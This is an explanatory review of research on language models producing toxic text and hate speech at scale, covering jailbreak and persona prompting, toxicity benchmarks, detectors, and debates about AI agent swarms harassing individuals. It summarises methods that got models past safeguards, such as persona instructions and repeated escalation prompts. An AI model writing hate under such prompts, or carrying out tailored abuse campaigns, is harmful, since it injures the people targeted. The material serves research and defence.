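# Can toxic text written by language models be spread at scale, and what harm does it do?

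## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People use these models to write letters, summaries and computer code, but the models can also write insults, threats and hate speech. Since at least 2020, researchers have studied how readily models produce such text and what might happen if someone used them to produce it in bulk.

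Language models can write short texts much faster than people can, and this is not disputed. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, took about 0.2 seconds to write a text of up to 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, it could write a thousand short posts in a little over three minutes, while a person typing one post a minute would need almost 17 hours.

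*PersonaHate* (2026), which describes a way to produce varied hateful text for training filters, starts from the premise that models can now write such text at scale and in many styles. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers could also automate the spreading and overwhelm the systems that platforms use to remove hate. The premise is only about writing, while the warning also depends on whether the posts stay up, who sees them and how they affect readers, which a model's speed does not determine.

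### Toxic text, hate speech and propaganda

Toxic text insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, or incites others against them. Researchers differ on exactly what the term covers. The definition used by Perspective API, a widely used scoring program from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, includes much ordinary rudeness. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the program's public description, defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

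Hate speech is one kind of toxic text. The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, defines it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are", such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. Calling a neighbour an idiot over a parking space is toxic but not hate speech, whereas abusing her for her religion is both. The UN leaves out remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith, so the definition covers attacks on believers but not mockery of their doctrine. It is not a legal definition, and it is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international human rights law prohibits, so a post can meet it without breaking that law. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, used the UN wording to label thousands of machine-written texts by hand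 and test how well filters catch them.

*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, distinguishes explicit toxic text, which contains swearwords and slurs, from implicit toxic text, which uses euphemism, sarcasm or metaphor and relies on the reader to supply the meaning. The survey uses "harassment" for attacks on particular people or groups, meant to intimidate or silence them. A hate campaign is a coordinated effort to direct many hateful messages at one person or group.

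Toxic text differs from propaganda that is false but civil, and the difference matters because most experiments on AI and influence are about persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on risks from AI, tabulates seven representative experiments on manipulation, with topics including conspiracy theories, policy issues, political propaganda and trivia questions. Nearly all of them measured how far people's stated beliefs moved, and none measured what abuse does to the person who receives it. A threat can frighten someone without changing her mind, so a finding on whether machine-written arguments persuade as well as human ones is weak evidence about the effects of machine-written threats.

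### How a model comes to write abuse, and what holds it back

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, many of them text from the web, and adjust it until it predicts the text well. The model learns grammar, facts and ways of speaking, including abusive ones, at the same time.

Abuse makes up a small share of the training text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classified three million web pages from three collections that developers use for pre-training, and found 2.1% to 4.1% of them toxic, in a broad sense that also covers pornography, self-harm and crime. Pages promoting hate or violence made up 0.2% to 0.3%, which would still be at least two million pages in a collection of a billion. These figures are rough because a language model labelled the pages,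 and in a check against human experts it missed about four in ten of the pages on hate and violence.

An experiment by Gehman and colleagues shows that toxic training text affects what a model writes. They gave GPT-2 the openings of harmless sentences and had it complete each one 25 times. For 48% of the openings, at least one completion was toxic. Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered the figure to 23%, while further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. In *OPT* (2022), Meta's researchers reported that their own model wrote toxic text more often than two rivals, and they suspected that the cause was the unmoderated social media posts in its training text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) describes the same problem in very small models. Researchers found that models in BabyLM, a contest for models that learn from no more than 100 million words, could produce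 hate speech, and later found racist and sexualised material in the text that the organisers had supplied.

In the second stage, post-training, developers shape how the model responds. One common method is to have people judge the model's answers, then reward it for the kind they prefer and penalise it for the kind they do not. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal.

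Safety training changes how a model tends to respond to requests, but it does not reliably remove what the model learned in pre-training. This makes jailbreaks possible, which are prompts that get a model to write what it would otherwise refuse. Developers have made jailbreaking harder, but a late 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure covers safeguards in general, not hate speech specifically.

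Whose computer the model runs on also matters. A hosted model runs on the developer's machines, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. This lets the developer screen requests and answers and close the accounts of people who break its rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes leading developers as relying on a combination of training, classifiers and enforced use policies.

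An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, are available for anyone to download. Users can run and retrain the model privately, without the developer's help. They can switch off any filter outside the model, and can undo the model's refusals by retraining it on harmful examples. The developer cannot recall the model after releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that copies stay in circulation even if hosting sites take a model down.

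According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months. That lag hardly matters for insults, which GPT-2 could already write. But not every open-weight model will produce hateful text. When Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench tests, the newer OpenAI models, one of them open-weight, wrote no hateful samples, while an open-weight model from the French company Mistral wrote the most.

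### Detectors, and how to read their scores

A detector is a classifier that scores a text for hate or toxicity, usually between 0 and 1. Its operator picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. Platforms use detectors to find posts for removal or review. AI companies use them to clean training text and to check what their models write.

Three numbers measure how well a detector works. Suppose a site receives 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The detector flags 80 posts, of which 60 are hateful and 20 are harmless.

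- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 60 out of 80, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 60 out of 100, or 0.60.
- The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.67 here. It runs from 0 to 1, and a detector needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

A lower threshold usually catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts, so recall goes up and precision goes down. Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective API on 491 web pages that experts had labelled for several kinds of harm. It reached an F1 of 0.63, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so most of what it flagged was toxic, but it missed about half of what it should have caught.

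Precision also depends on how rare hate is. On a busier site with 10,000 posts, of which 100 are again hateful, the same detector still catches 60 hateful posts. But at the same error rate it now flags 220 harmless ones, so precision drops from 0.75 to about 0.21. Nearly half of the texts that Shen and colleagues used to test detectors were hateful, whereas Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 0.1% to 3% for abusive or toxic content online. A detector with respectable precision in research tests can therefore send a platform's moderators mostly false alarms.

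Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the program and argue that its score corresponds neither to how severe a text is nor to how many people would object to it. Jigsaw also retrained the program without fixed version numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore the sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Gehman and colleagues used the 2020 version for their GPT-2 results, so the gap between their toxic and non-toxic training runs is more trustworthy than any single percentage they reported. Nobody will be able to run the comparison again after December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

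### From writing to harm

A hateful text does nothing while it sits on its author's computer. Someone has to compose it and post it. It then has to survive moderation, and other people have to see it, before it can affect anyone. A simple product captures this chain:

harm = N × p × v × h

N is the number of texts written, and p is the share that are posted and stay up. v is the average number of views per surviving post, and h is the average harm per view. Nobody has a good unit for h, so the formula is more useful for comparing situations than for calculating total harm.

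If half of 1,000 posts survive and each survivor gets 200 views, they get 100,000 views in total. If a model writes 100 times as many posts, half still survive, and each survivor still gets 200 views, the total rises to 10 million. But people have limited time, and feeds show a limited number of posts. If the total attention available for this material is fixed, the 50,000 surviving posts share the same 100,000 views, two each, and the extra posts add no views. The result could also fall between these cases. For example, if views per post fall to 50, the total is 2.5 million, or 25 times the original.

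The evidence on v does not clearly support either extreme. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and an observational study in which toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger trees of replies than other conversations did. Toxic posts can apparently draw attention that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, perhaps off the platform, which makes it doubtful that total attention is strictly fixed. Neither study shows what happens to the average post when the number of posts rises a hundredfold.

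The factors can also depend on each other. A large number of posts may alert moderators and lower p, or overwhelm them and raise p. A language model directly lowers only the cost of increasing N. Getting text in front of people often costs more than producing it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes about manipulative content.

The increase in toxic text due to models is the amount beyond what people would have written anyway. If a model writes 1,000 posts for someone who would otherwise have typed 400 by hand, it has added 600. Counting machine-written posts online therefore overstates the increase wherever they replace human ones. The count can also miss part of the increase, if people who would never have written abuse themselves use a model and pass the result off as their own.

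More importantly, the formula leaves out abuse aimed at a particular person. If the 1,000 messages go to one woman's inbox and half get through, the result is 500 views, all of them hers. With the same h, the formula puts the harm at one two-hundredth of that in the public example, which is plainly too low. Such campaigns long predate current models. Shen and colleagues cite a count of 19,253 anti-Semitic tweets sent to journalists during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The harm to a target depends on whether the threats are credible, whether the messages keep coming and how much the sender seems to know about her. It need not grow with views, since one message that names her street can be worse than a thousand that don't.

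## Three views of how large the danger is

Researchers disagree about what has kept hate campaigns small. Some think it is the work of writing the text, which models have made easy, while others think it is readers' limited attention, which models do not increase. People concerned with harassment doubt that audience size is the right thing to measure.

Most of the published argument is about propaganda and elections. Before the 2024 US election, Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* described two camps, one expecting a deluge of misinformation and the other expecting more misinformation but little effect. Neither prediction is about threats or abuse, so the arguments apply only partly to hate.

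### Cheap writing removes a real limit

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use large models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The uses it feared included automated abuse on social media, along with fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

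The decision divided AI researchers. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it because fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) of the teaching group fast.ai estimated that copying the model would cost around $100,000, including trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could afford that, but most of the small groups that might defend against one could not. He valued the few months of warning that the delay would give, but feared that defenders would spend them without the tool they needed to study. He said he did not know which choice was right.

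OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, misuse of the 774-million version could still have changed the plan to release the largest one. OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, that the talk had declined by mid-May, and that those involved showed little technical understanding. The staff found no large-scale misuse and no clear evidence that people were sharing malicious code, though they warned that they could not see what states were doing. By then students had built their own copies of the model, so withholding it no longer achieved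 much.

Both sides can cite this episode. Hate groups may have ignored GPT-2 because they were never short of text, or because it was awkward to run. In the second case, an easier tool would change their behaviour. Solaiman and colleagues expected simple public interfaces to attract unskilled users, and ChatGPT provided one in late 2022.

Musser (2023) made the argument from cost more exact in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, which compares what a propagandist pays for posts written by people and by models. He used press reports on Russian operations to estimate that writers earn between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and produce 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average cost of about $0.44 per post. Generating a post with a model cost about one cent in computing.

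Most operators would want a person to check the machine's work, which raises the price. Suppose a person can review posts α times as fast as she can write them, a share p of the model's posts are usable, and c is the computing cost of each. A usable post then costs

(w/(αL) + c) / p

If reviewing is five times as fast as writing and half the posts are usable, each usable post costs ($0.088 + $0.01) / 0.5, or about $0.20, which is less than half the price of a handwritten post. The model stops saving money when fewer than about 22% of its posts are usable. Musser varied the ratio of reviewing speed to writing speed (α) from 2 to 10 and found that using a model starts to save money when roughly 25% of its posts are usable. For a highly reliable model, the saving reached 70%. He also found that monitoring by AI companies does little to raise a propagandist's costs when an open model is available.

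Insults need less checking than propaganda because they do not have to persuade anyone or fit a carefully built persona, so p is probably higher for abuse. But many people post hate without being paid, so a model saves them time and effort rather than wages.

Language models can also produce many versions of the same message. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how political operatives used networks of automated accounts between 2014 and 2016 to push topics into Twitter's trending lists. They could not write enough original posts for all those accounts, so many accounts posted the same words, and investigators could find the network by matching the text. Twitter also changed its trending algorithm to reduce the effect of bots. Some well-funded state propagandists responded by moving to more developed personas,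 which people ran by hand. With a language model, an operator can run a large number of accounts and have each one make the same accusation in different words.

Goldstein and colleagues cite a field experiment that gives an idea of how well machine-written text passes for human. Researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics and at the same rate on others. This suggests that readers will not recognize machine-written text by its style. The emails were civil, however, and a filter that looks for hostility can work without identifying who wrote a message.

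The newest part of the argument is about the accounts themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) discusses groups of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out actions. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in different voices, adjust to people's responses, operate across platforms and need little supervision. One person could run thousands of personas this way. The swarm could find the communities most open to a message, try many versions of the message and keep the ones that get a reaction.

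Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose staff posted on Twitter during the 2016 US election. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that relying on human labour limited the agency, and that AI could remove this limit. They say the resulting harms would depend on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts. They mostly describe what AI swarms could do, and do not report on one caught in operation.

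Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) are less cautious in *Beyond Spam Bots*, written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. They argue that anyone can already build such a system from commercial tools. They divide the work among five agents, one each to find vulnerable communities, invent personas, write the posts, manage the accounts and measure the results. They also describe a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine, in which invented characters such as a concerned doctor and an anxious patient talk to each other in front of real users. By their figures, the campaign reached more than 85,000 people, and 347 real users repeated its claims.

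Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not make clear whether the campaign ran on real platforms or in a simulation, or how they measured its reach. If it was live, those figures would be strong evidence that machines can find an audience as well as write. They also urge Western governments to develop similar systems, so they have some interest in showing that the systems work. And a rumour about medicine can win over worried readers in a way that open abuse of a minority might not.

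### The forecast of daily attacks by mid-2024

In *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, Johnson, Sear and Illari (2024) predicted that malicious uses of AI would occur daily by the middle of 2024. Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, told the university's news service that "until our study there was no science of this threat" (*Malicious AI Activity Likely to Escalate into Daily Occurrence in 2024*, GW Today, 2024).

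The researchers began by mapping online communities, such as Facebook pages and Telegram channels. They classed a community as a bad actor if at least two of its 20 latest posts contained hate speech, extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism. They expected these groups to prefer simple models like GPT-2, which run on a laptop and have no filter. These groups and the mainstream communities they linked to had more than a billion members in total, counting a person once for each community they had joined. That total does not measure how many members saw anything hateful.

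For the timing, Johnson and colleagues used a formula from earlier work on insurgents and hackers, who tend to attack more often as they gain experience:

τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−β)

Here τ₁ is the first gap between attacks, τₙ is the nth gap, and β sets how quickly the gaps shrink. The researchers had no reliable data on AI attacks, so they took values from cyberattacks and from automated attacks on financial markets. They set τ₁ at about 100 days and wrote log β ≈ 2. That would make β equal to 100 and the second gap far shorter than a second, so they presumably meant that β is about 2. The second gap is then 25 days, the third is 11, and the tenth is one day, so daily attacks begin about five months after the first attack.

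The published calculation does not say when the five months start, so they can't be converted into a date. *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2023), a preprint from August 2023, used the same values and predicted daily attacks by early 2024. The journal version, published in January 2024, moved the date to mid-2024. Each date falls roughly five months after the version that contains it. The researchers called their estimates crude and said that real events could improve them, but the forecast is hard to rely on because its date moved while its inputs stayed the same.

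Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as an attack. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined WIRED magazine's list of known AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. They counted 78 cases, 39 of which were meant to deceive. Another list, from the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries going back to September 2023. Daily attacks would have produced about 180 in the second half of 2024 alone. But both lists cover only publicly known cases related to elections, and neither is a count of machine-written text.

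The answer is very different if every post counts as an attack. According to *AI-driven disinformation*, a paper with policy recommendations, US authorities exposed a Russian network in July 2024 that used AI software to run nearly 1,000 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter). One network of that size could produce hundreds of posts a day. So the forecast was probably right if it counts posts, though few people would find that alarming. The lists of known cases do not support the more alarming reading, that there is a separate operation every day. The forecast also doesn't estimate how much hate models have added.

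This is one of a long series of alarms, which critics regard as the best objection to the argument from cheap writing. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019, the US election in 2020 and Meta's open model LLaMA in 2023. They had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion from any language model. People who worry about cheap writing can reply that GPT-2 took skill to use, that a campaign with LLaMA still needed someone to run the accounts, and that agents can now do much of that work. They can add that language models could be used for a great deal of abuse without changing votes. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend more on what agents will do and less on writing.

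### Attention is the limit

The opposing argument is that the internet already contains more falsehood than anyone wants. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that extra misinformation will spread only if it was previously scarce or if people wanted more than they could find. They think neither is true. Misinformation was cheap to produce before language models, it is rarely behind a paywall, and many misleading posts go unnoticed.

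Demand explains who reads misinformation. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small and very active minority consumes most of it. This minority has the same access as everyone else but is more likely to distrust institutions or be strongly partisan. Simon and colleagues find the same pattern between countries. Conspiracy theories are available everywhere online but are more popular where corruption is worse. A model that writes another million posts does not make people more distrustful or give them more time to read, so each post gets fewer views on average.

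They answer the argument from quality in a similar way. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods. Models can also help honest journalists write better. Reliable content is so much more common that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. The systems that deliver personalised messages to chosen readers already existed, and studies of targeted political advertising have found small effects that vary with the context.

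Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the main obstacle to spreading misinformation is distribution, which models do not make easier. They estimated that making any of the 39 deceptive items in the WIRED list without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the 2024 US election and found that crude fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. Crude fakes work because the people who share them mostly already agree with the message. On this view, extra material competes for the same readers and rarely reaches anyone new.

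Musser's figures are consistent with this view because his saving of up to 70% applies only to writing. He notes that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding places to post than on writing. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, a 70% saving on it lowers the total by 14%, which is unlikely to turn a small campaign into a huge one.

The argument as applied to hate is that anyone who wants to read abuse of immigrants or Jews can already find more than they have time to read. Machine-written posts would mostly reach people who already read such material, and many would reach nobody. This seems plausible for forums where hate is the main subject, but less convincing for replies under a popular video or news story, where readers come for something else and see the abuse anyway.

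The main objection is that distribution is becoming automatic too. The account-managing agent that Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe would create accounts, disguise where they connect from and time their posts. Swarms could also like each other's posts so that ranking systems treat them as popular. Platforms have also changed how they choose what to show. Zeve Sanderson, who directs New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, explains in Scientific American's *How AI Bots Could Sabotage 2024 Elections around the World* (2024) that people used to see mostly posts from accounts they followed. TikTok's feed adds posts from accounts that users do not follow, and other platforms have copied it. A new account with no followers therefore has a better chance of reaching strangers than in 2016.

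Defenders of the attention argument can answer that a feed still has a limited number of places, no matter who competes for them. Schroeder and colleagues partly support this point, though they are on the other side of the dispute. They expect that if AI posts flood the feeds, users and ranking systems may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would keep most machine-written posts from being read, but it would also bury ordinary people's posts. A flood could therefore do damage even if hardly anyone read the AI posts.

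Defenders of the attention argument acknowledge gaps in its evidence. Simon and colleagues relied mostly on research from wealthy democracies and could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since examined the risks in Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their analysis may fit best in polarised countries with close races, where parties already reach most voters. Some of the reasoning is also out of date. In 2023, Simon and colleagues could argue that models had no direct information about the people they were writing to, but an agent with web access can look a person up before writing to her.

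None of this has changed the minds of the argument's main proponents. Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject in a longer paper. In *Generative AI and elections*, their summary of it for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, they still judged the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". Their evidence on elections is good, but it shows much less about abuse, because people receive threats whether or not they want them.

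### Reach is the wrong measure

People who study or campaign against harassment often judge the danger by what happens to the person under attack, not by how many others see the messages. A few messages can be enough to do harm. No single text established this view in the debate over language models, but its main elements appear in work on other questions, including some by people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated.

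OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 contains an early version of this view, quoting a description of political actors who use fake accounts and paid teams to abuse individuals until they are "afraid to speak, or difficult to be heard or believed". Such a campaign succeeds when its target goes quiet, even if the public never believes the smears or sees them.

Schroeder and colleagues describe how a swarm of thousands of personas could do this by directing "overwhelming, tailored abuse" at a journalist, politician, academic or whistleblower. Each persona would look like a separate person and adjust to the target's replies. The target could not easily tell the attack from real public anger, and blocking one account would not stop the others. Platform staff would also struggle to tell the difference, and by the time they did, "targets may have withdrawn from public life". The researchers count this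 withdrawal as a political harm too, because everyone else loses a critical voice.

The attention argument barely applies to such a case, because it assumes that readers choose what to look at and that posts compete for their attention. A person under attack does not choose what she is sent, and the sender needs only her address or username. If 200 accounts each send her one message, she may think that 200 strangers hate her.

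Several proponents of the attention argument accept this much. Simon and colleagues warn that alarm about misinformation can overshadow other problems, such as AI-generated pornography of women who did not consent, which does harm even if the images "do not scale up". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay likewise caution that a focus on elections can draw attention away from other harms. To show that AI did little to mislead voters, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that people in India's 2024 election used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. For research on harassment, it would also matter whom the trolls targeted.

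Those who take this view also put much of the responsibility on companies. One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, which posted on Twitter and adapted its replies to what people wrote to it. Trolls fed it offensive phrases, it began to post offensive messages of its own, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. The trolls didn't need their own model or a network of fake accounts, because Microsoft had provided a model that already had an audience. Solaiman and colleagues concluded from this that developers should design products with malicious users in mind.

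Platforms make similar choices when they decide who can message a stranger, how soon a new account can reply and what happens when hundreds of accounts attack one person. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that companies will always choose well, because fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They expect platforms to act when abuse threatens to drive users away, but to reduce it to a tolerable level rather than eliminate it. Some remedies would also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Requiring people to post under their real names, for instance, might deter bots, but it would expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely.

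The problem with this view is that people can write a few harmful messages without help, as they did when they sent anti-Semitic tweets to journalists in 2016. If a few messages are enough to do the damage, a model might add very little, and worrying about models could distract from the people who do the harassing.

A good answer to this is that a model can increase the number of targets. Suppose someone wants to send 50 messages to each person on a list, and each message mentions something specific about the recipient. At three minutes per message, that takes two and a half hours per person. A list of 1,000 people would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and few people would do that much. An agent could do the writing in an afternoon. On this view, scale still matters, but the main measure is the number of people attacked. The answer shows only that such a campaign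 is feasible. Someone would still have to want to run it, and it would have to get past the platforms' defences.

### Where the views part

Each position depends on facts that researchers can check:

- The argument from cheap writing requires models that produce usable hate on request, at least for people who know which model to choose.
- It also requires that filters and investigators miss a campaign once every message has its own wording.
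- The argument from attention holds only if the average number of views per post falls about as fast as the number of posts rises.
- It fails if automated accounts can gain followers, or places in strangers' feeds, almost as cheaply as models can write.
- The argument from harassment requires that abuse from machine-run accounts hurts its target about as much as abuse from people, even when nobody else sees it.
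- Its practical advice is right only if changes to products and platforms prevent more harm than restrictions on the models do.

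## How often language models write hate on request

The argument that language models make hate cheaper to produce depends on the models writing it when asked. Since 2020, researchers have measured how often models comply, and the results range from 0% to more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference comes from which model was tested and how the request was worded. Some researchers also counted any rude text, rather than only hate speech.

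### Early tests, 2020 to 2024

The first large tests measured how often models write toxic text without being asked to. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues had five models complete about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than the far smaller GPT-2. In 25 tries per opening, GPT-3 wrote something toxic at least once for 50% of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones.

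Counting an opening if any one of its 25 completions is toxic makes toxic completions look more common than they were. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 would mean a risk of about 2.7% per completion. The true average was higher because some openings were riskier than others, but most completions were probably harmless.

Gehman and colleagues also tried some remedies on GPT-2. When they banned a list of swearwords and slurs, the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text fell only from 48% to 43%. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier while it wrote reduced the share to 17%. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because they allowed it only 10 tries per opening. The method was also slow, taking 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2. Neither remedy enabled the model to recognise and decline harmful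 requests.

ChatGPT did decline such requests, and *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested how consistently. In March 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5, the model behind it, for negative remarks about more than 120 subjects, including religions, races, countries and professions. With no further instructions, it complied 13% of the time. When the researchers gave it a persona, using the setting where app developers put standing instructions, it complied 38% of the time as "a normal person", 86% when imitating dictators and 96% as "a bad person". Its average toxicity score on Perspective API rose from 0.11 with no persona to 0.62 as the bad person.

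Not all of this was hate speech. The subjects included doctors, forms of government and singing, and the researchers scored each subject by the worst of five answers. But the scoring can't explain the jump from 13% to 96%, because those figures measure how often the model answered at all. Whether the model refused evidently depended on the character it was playing.

Google's PaLM 2 usually wrote toxic text when researchers asked for it repeatedly. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024) began each run with a sentence saying that the members of some group were nice people, or that they were not. They asked the model to make the sentence more toxic, then to keep doing the same to its own answers until Google's safety filter blocked a request or the model repeated itself. They tested 1,266 groups (193 nationalities, 1,023 ethnic groups and 50 religions),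 with two starting sentences and 30 combinations of settings for each. Of the 75,960 runs, 70,477 (93%) produced at least one toxic text, and the average run produced about five. Many of the texts called for violence, which neither starting sentence had mentioned.

The filter protected some groups better than others. It blocked the first request in 24% of runs about religions and 11% of runs about nationalities, but in only 5% of runs about ethnic groups, many of them minorities.

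The 93% figure is for PaLM 2 at its most permissive, because the researchers set the filter to block only what it rated as very likely to be harmful. Google strengthened its safeguards after learning of the results. Dutta and colleagues got similar texts from several open-weight models, including Vicuna and Mistral 7B, while GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 resisted. The model that complied 96% of the time with a persona resisted repeated requests here, so a good result on one kind of test is a poor guide to how a model will do on another.

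### The same requests, put to nine models

HateBench allows a better comparison because every model received the same requests and the researchers counted hate speech rather than rudeness. Shen and colleagues used six short prompts that researchers had already tried on ChatGPT. Three asked for something negative about a group, and three for something positive or neutral. They used each prompt three times for each of 34 groups, making 612 requests. Each of the six models received all 612 once without a jailbreak and once inside each of two jailbreaks, so the models wrote 11,016 texts in total. Two researchers labelled each text as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and a third settled disagreements.

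Plain requests produced 340 hateful texts out of 3,672, or 9%. Half the prompts asked for nothing negative, so the rate for the negative ones was at most 19%. Under the jailbreaks, 3,301 of 7,344 texts were hateful, or 45%.

GPT-3.5 wrote the most hate, with 1,079 hateful texts out of 1,836. Only 918 of its texts answered negative prompts, so at least 161 of the hateful ones answered prompts that asked for something positive or neutral. The jailbreaks apparently changed how the model wrote about everything, much as the bad persona had.

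Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same prompts, groups and jailbreaks. They added three newer models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b from OpenAI, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model again wrote 1,836 texts. The table compares their counts with those from 2025.

| Model | Hateful texts, 2025 | Hateful texts, 2026 | Refusals, 2025 | Refusals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
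| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 | – | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | – | 0 | – | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 1,253 | – | 6 |

The nine models together wrote 734 hateful texts in response to plain requests (13%) and 4,320 under the jailbreaks (39%). Excluding refusals, the share of texts that were hateful was fairly similar across the targeted groups, ranging from 39% to 55%.

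The averages combine very different results from different developers. Three of the four OpenAI models wrote no hate, while Mistral's model wrote it 68% of the time and refused only six requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b are both small open-weight models, so whether a model is hosted or downloadable does not explain the difference.

### How far to trust the fall

The two sets of counts are not fully comparable. Becker and colleagues used the same versions of four open-weight models (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) as the original study, but the number of hateful texts from these models rose by about half, from 2,241 to 3,346. The difference must therefore come from how the two teams ran the models or labelled the results.

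Labelling probably explains part of it. Shen and colleagues read every text themselves, while Becker and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, do most of the labelling. They checked 900 of its labels by hand and agreed with 87.6% of them. GPT-5-mini called 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless. Correcting for this imbalance would lower the total of 5,054 hateful texts to roughly 4,300.

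The labels were least reliable for OPT, where people and GPT-5-mini disagreed on 36% of the texts. The original labellers also agreed less on OPT's texts than on GPT-3.5's, scoring 0.61 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The jump in OPT's count from 310 to 742 is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

These problems make the fall for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more credible, because the change of method seems to have raised the other counts. The hand check also found no labelling errors in 100 texts from GPT-5-nano and 100 from GPT-OSS-20b.

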